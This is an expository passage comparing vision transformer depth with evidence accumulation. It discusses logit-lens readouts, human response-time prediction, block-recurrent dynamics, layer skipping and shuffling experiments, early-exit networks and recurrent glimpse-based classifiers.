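Suppose the logit lens gives dog a logit margin over wolf of 1, 2 and 3 after three successive blocks. In one network, attention adds evidence to the class token from a different patch in each block, first an ear, then the muzzle, then the tail. In another, the class token already holds all the evidence after block 1, but two thirds of it is in an entry that the final classifier does not use. Blocks 2 and 3 each move half of that portion into an entry that the classifier uses. The logit lens gives the same margins for both networks, although only the first accumulates evidence in the class token over the three blocks.

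A linear probe could help distinguish them, because its accuracy would rise with depth in the first network and stay flat in the second. The probe curves in *Lab Note* rise with depth, which fits the first network better. But they would also rise if later layers only made existing information easier to separate, as in Alain and Bengio's convolutional networks.

Cutting the class token off from the image tokens after block 1 would be a more direct test. The margin would stay at 1 in the first network and still reach 3 in the second, although in a real model the cut itself could also lower the margin.

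### Human accuracy and response times

In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tested whether layer-by-layer scores help predict how people respond to the same pictures. They used ViT-Small and ViT-Base, which both have 12 blocks, and 17 sets of altered images that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021 with human responses. Twelve of the sets degrade the pictures by varying amounts, for instance with noise, and others change their style. The participants chose among 16 categories, such as chair and dog, and the data include their accuracy and response times.

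The researchers applied the logit lens to the class token after every block. From each readout they calculated the entropy of the class probabilities, the log probability of the correct category and its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place and 1/2 for second. They summarised each quantity's curve across layers by the sum of its values and by the layer with the biggest fall, for entropy, or the biggest rise, for the other two.

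Hu and colleagues started with a baseline regression that predicted the human responses from final-layer values alone. They then added one layer-based measure at a time and used Bayes factors, which compare how well two models account for the data, to test whether the predictions improved. The predictions improved in many cases, for both images and text. The same was true when the baseline used middle-layer values instead. The paper plots the vision results without stating the values, so it supports a general claim of improvement better than any specific number.

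These improvements link what is difficult for the network to what is difficult for people, but they are weak evidence of accumulation. Only the layer where the largest change occurs depends on the order of the layers. The sum over layers does not, and it may help simply because twelve readouts measure an image's difficulty more reliably than one.

The regressions also account for differences between participants but not between individual images. If several people saw the same image, the regressions would treat their responses as independent even though the image's difficulty affected them all, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

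For images, the measures predicted accuracy better than response time. This was true even of the entropy measures, which in the text tasks explained more of the variation in signs of effort, such as response time, than in accuracy. Response times for images may have been harder to predict because they included the time taken to find and select one of 16 answers. But a general measure of difficulty can predict accuracy without any accumulation, so a close match to response times would have been stronger evidence of accumulation.

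Hu and colleagues also tested whether a tempting wrong answer leads before the correct one overtakes it. They did this only in language models, because the image sets do not pair each correct category with a particular wrong one. For example, they compared the scores of Springfield and Chicago as the capital of Illinois at every layer. Their "change of mind" measure is the wrong answer's largest lead at any layer, minus any lead it still has at the final layer. In the worked example, dog's margins over wolf were −0.26, −0.24 and +0.30, so the measure would be 0.26.

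The measure was generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer in the tasks about capitals and animal categories, but not in those about gender bias and syllogisms. In the capitals task, OLMo-2 13B favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the capital in later ones. GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B favoured the capital throughout.

Pictures that combine one object's outline with another's texture would allow a similar test on vision transformers. A high score would still need to be checked with another readout, because wolf's early lead in the worked example could come from the position of its class row.

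### Whether blocks repeat the same operation

If depth worked like time, neighbouring blocks should do roughly the same thing. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared each token's states at every pair of layers and found that the layers fall into a few consecutive groups, or phases, with similar states. They then trained a substitute network, Raptor, to reproduce the output of DINOv2 Base and its states after every layer. Raptor has one block per phase and applies each block repeatedly. They measured accuracy with linear probes on ImageNet.

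| Network | Distinct blocks | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raptor | 2 | 81.2 |
| Raptor | 3 | 83.0 |
| Raptor | 4 | 83.2 |
| DINOv2 | 12 | 84.5 |

In the four-block version, the phases are layers 1 to 4, 5 to 7, 8 to 10 and 11 to 12. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) notes that Raptor falls short of the network it imitates and leaves open whether a single block could replace the whole stack.

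Raptor's accuracy shows that a few blocks can imitate twelve, but the original twelve may still work differently from one another. A trained block can respond differently to different states, and Raptor's blocks also receive the number of the layer they are imitating. That number helps but isn't essential, since adding it raised the accuracy of a partly developed three-block version from 72.7 to 75.2 per cent. A more serious problem is that Raptor reproduced the states of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones, so some of the apparent repetition must come from the architecture.

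Jacobs and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing one, two or three of DINOv2's original layers with other layers from the same model. Accuracy held up when the replacements came from the same phase, and collapsed when they came from a different one. Layers within a phase are therefore fairly interchangeable in this model, even though each has its own weights.

The class token changes less steadily than this suggests. In the much larger DINOv2-Giant, its direction turned sharply in the last layers, whereas the image tokens increasingly moved together. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) similarly found that, towards the end of the network, states from different blocks became more alike when compared using all tokens but less alike when compared using only the class token. Both this late turn and the shuffling experiments, in which class tokens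 mattered only in the last few layers, fit a late transfer of evidence from the image tokens better than a steady build-up in the class token.

Jacobs and colleagues also pushed states slightly in random directions and found that the states then moved back towards their original path. In the drift-diffusion model, a disturbance stays in the total, so adding 0.5 to $x$ raises every later value by 0.5 until $x$ reaches a bound. The result therefore seems more consistent with a network that corrects disturbances than with one that only adds up evidence.

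However, the measurements compare only the directions of the states, and the states grow longer with depth. A disturbance of length 0.1 at a right angle to a state of length 1 turns the state by about 6 degrees. If later layers lengthen the state to 10 and leave the disturbance unchanged, the angle shrinks to about 0.6 degrees without any correction. Comparing the size of the disturbance across layers before normalisation would help to show whether later layers correct it or only lengthen the state.

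### Skipping, repeating and reordering blocks

Removing one of many small terms changes a sum only slightly, and reordering the terms does not change it at all. A network that only accumulated evidence should therefore still perform well when researchers skip or reorder its blocks.

In language models, Belrose and colleagues found that deleting any single layer except the first hardly affected the predictions. Vision transformers vary more. According to *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, smaller ones lose accuracy quickly when a few blocks are missing. But in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) removed 8 of DINOv2-Giant's 40 blocks without retraining, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent of its original value.

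The method removes the blocks whose outputs are most similar to their inputs. The small loss from removing them could mean that each block adds a little evidence that other blocks can replace, or that the removed blocks did very little. Removing blocks at random would be a better test of accumulation.

Repeating a block could continue a process of refinement, but it cannot supply an independent sample, because the image is the same and the computation has no noise. In *Inference-Path Optimization via Circuit Duplication in Frozen Visual Transformers*, Rost (2026) classified underwater photographs into 20 categories by running a range of blocks in a 12-block DINOv3 model twice, for example the third to sixth, before continuing to the end. With five labelled images per category, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.665 to 0.735 when each category had its own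 repeated range.

That comparison favours repetition, because Rost could use validation images to choose among 66 ranges for each category, whereas the baseline had only the standard path. Using one range for all categories gave a smaller improvement. Rost also fitted new classifiers for every range, so the gain does not show that a second pass raises an existing classifier's margins. Rost suggests that residual connections make repetition possible, but calls this explanation speculative.

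Reordering the blocks is far more damaging. In *LayerShuffle*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) ran the blocks of a ViT-B/16 in arbitrary order, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.6 per cent to below 1 per cent. After further training with randomly ordered blocks, the model reached about 63 per cent in arbitrary order and 75 per cent in the original order. A vision transformer can therefore learn to depend much less on block order, but it does not do so in ordinary training.

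A complete shuffle is a harsh test, since it can put the last block first. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) reordered only the middle layers of language models. Performance declined gradually and remained better than when the same layers were skipped. The layer swaps in DINOv2 suggest that vision transformers might also tolerate reordering within a phase. If so, depth would resemble repeated steps in time within each phase, but not across the whole network.

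### Networks with accumulation built in

Early-exit networks, such as the one in *LGViT*, add the missing stopping rule by stopping at the first internal classifier, or exit, that is confident enough. Bakhtiarnia, Zhang and Iosifidis (2021), in *Single-Layer Vision Transformers for More Accurate Early Exits with Less Overhead*, also describe interrupting the network at a deadline and using the answer from the latest available exit. They add their own exits, built from a transformer layer, to convolutional networks, but also discuss ViT-EE, which has exits on a vision transformer.

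We can add such a rule to the worked example by stopping as soon as dog or wolf leads the other by a set amount, the bound. With a bound of 0.25, the network stops after block 1 and outputs "wolf", because wolf leads by 0.26. With a bound of 0.28, it continues to block 3 and outputs "dog". As in the drift-diffusion model, the higher bound takes longer to reach, and here it gives the correct answer.

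The early-exit rule gives each image its own decision time, but it doesn't necessarily change how the network processes the image. If researchers freeze the network and train only the exits, as with linear probes, the network's states stay the same. Training the network and exits together changes those states, because the early layers must produce class evidence that the exits can use.

Other designs make the steps more alike. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) replaces the stack of blocks with a single block $F$, applied repeatedly:

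$$x^t = F(x^{t-1}), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T .$$

Every step then uses the same weights, and researchers can follow one attention head from step to step. The head's effect may still differ between steps because the state changes.

In cascaded networks, such as those Iuzzolino, Mozer and Bengio developed in 2021, layers update in parallel, so a rough answer is available early and can improve as more fully processed signals arrive. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Subramanian and colleagues in which such networks were more similar to people under time pressure.

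*EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) describes an image classifier that receives new evidence from the image itself at every step. The model takes a short series of glimpses, each made up of a small central crop and a view of the surroundings. A convolutional network processes the crop. The model also keeps two recurrent states, which are vectors it updates after each glimpse. One helps choose the next location, and the other combines the glimpses into a classification. The model samples each new location from a probability distribution, so its path can vary on the same image.

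| Model | New evidence at each step | Randomness | Same weights or rule at each step | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standard vision transformer | Only for individual tokens, through attention | No | No | No |
| Early-exit vision transformer | Only for individual tokens, through attention | No | No | Yes |
| Vision transformer with one shared block | Only for individual tokens, through attention | No | Yes | No |
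| EVA | Yes, from new glimpses | Yes | Yes | No, it takes a fixed number of glimpses |

On CIFAR-10, EVA was 79.8 per cent accurate, compared with 78.0 per cent for a ResNet18 that processed the whole picture at once. Pan and colleagues trained EVA with class labels and no recordings of human gaze, then compared its glimpses with where people looked. They did not test whether EVA takes longer on pictures that people are slow to classify.

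Their experiments also suggest that a network with accumulation built in may make little use of it. Stronger image features can raise accuracy while reducing the need for informative glimpses. A version with the convolutional network but without EVA's controls on where glimpses are taken and how they are combined was among the worst at matching human gaze.
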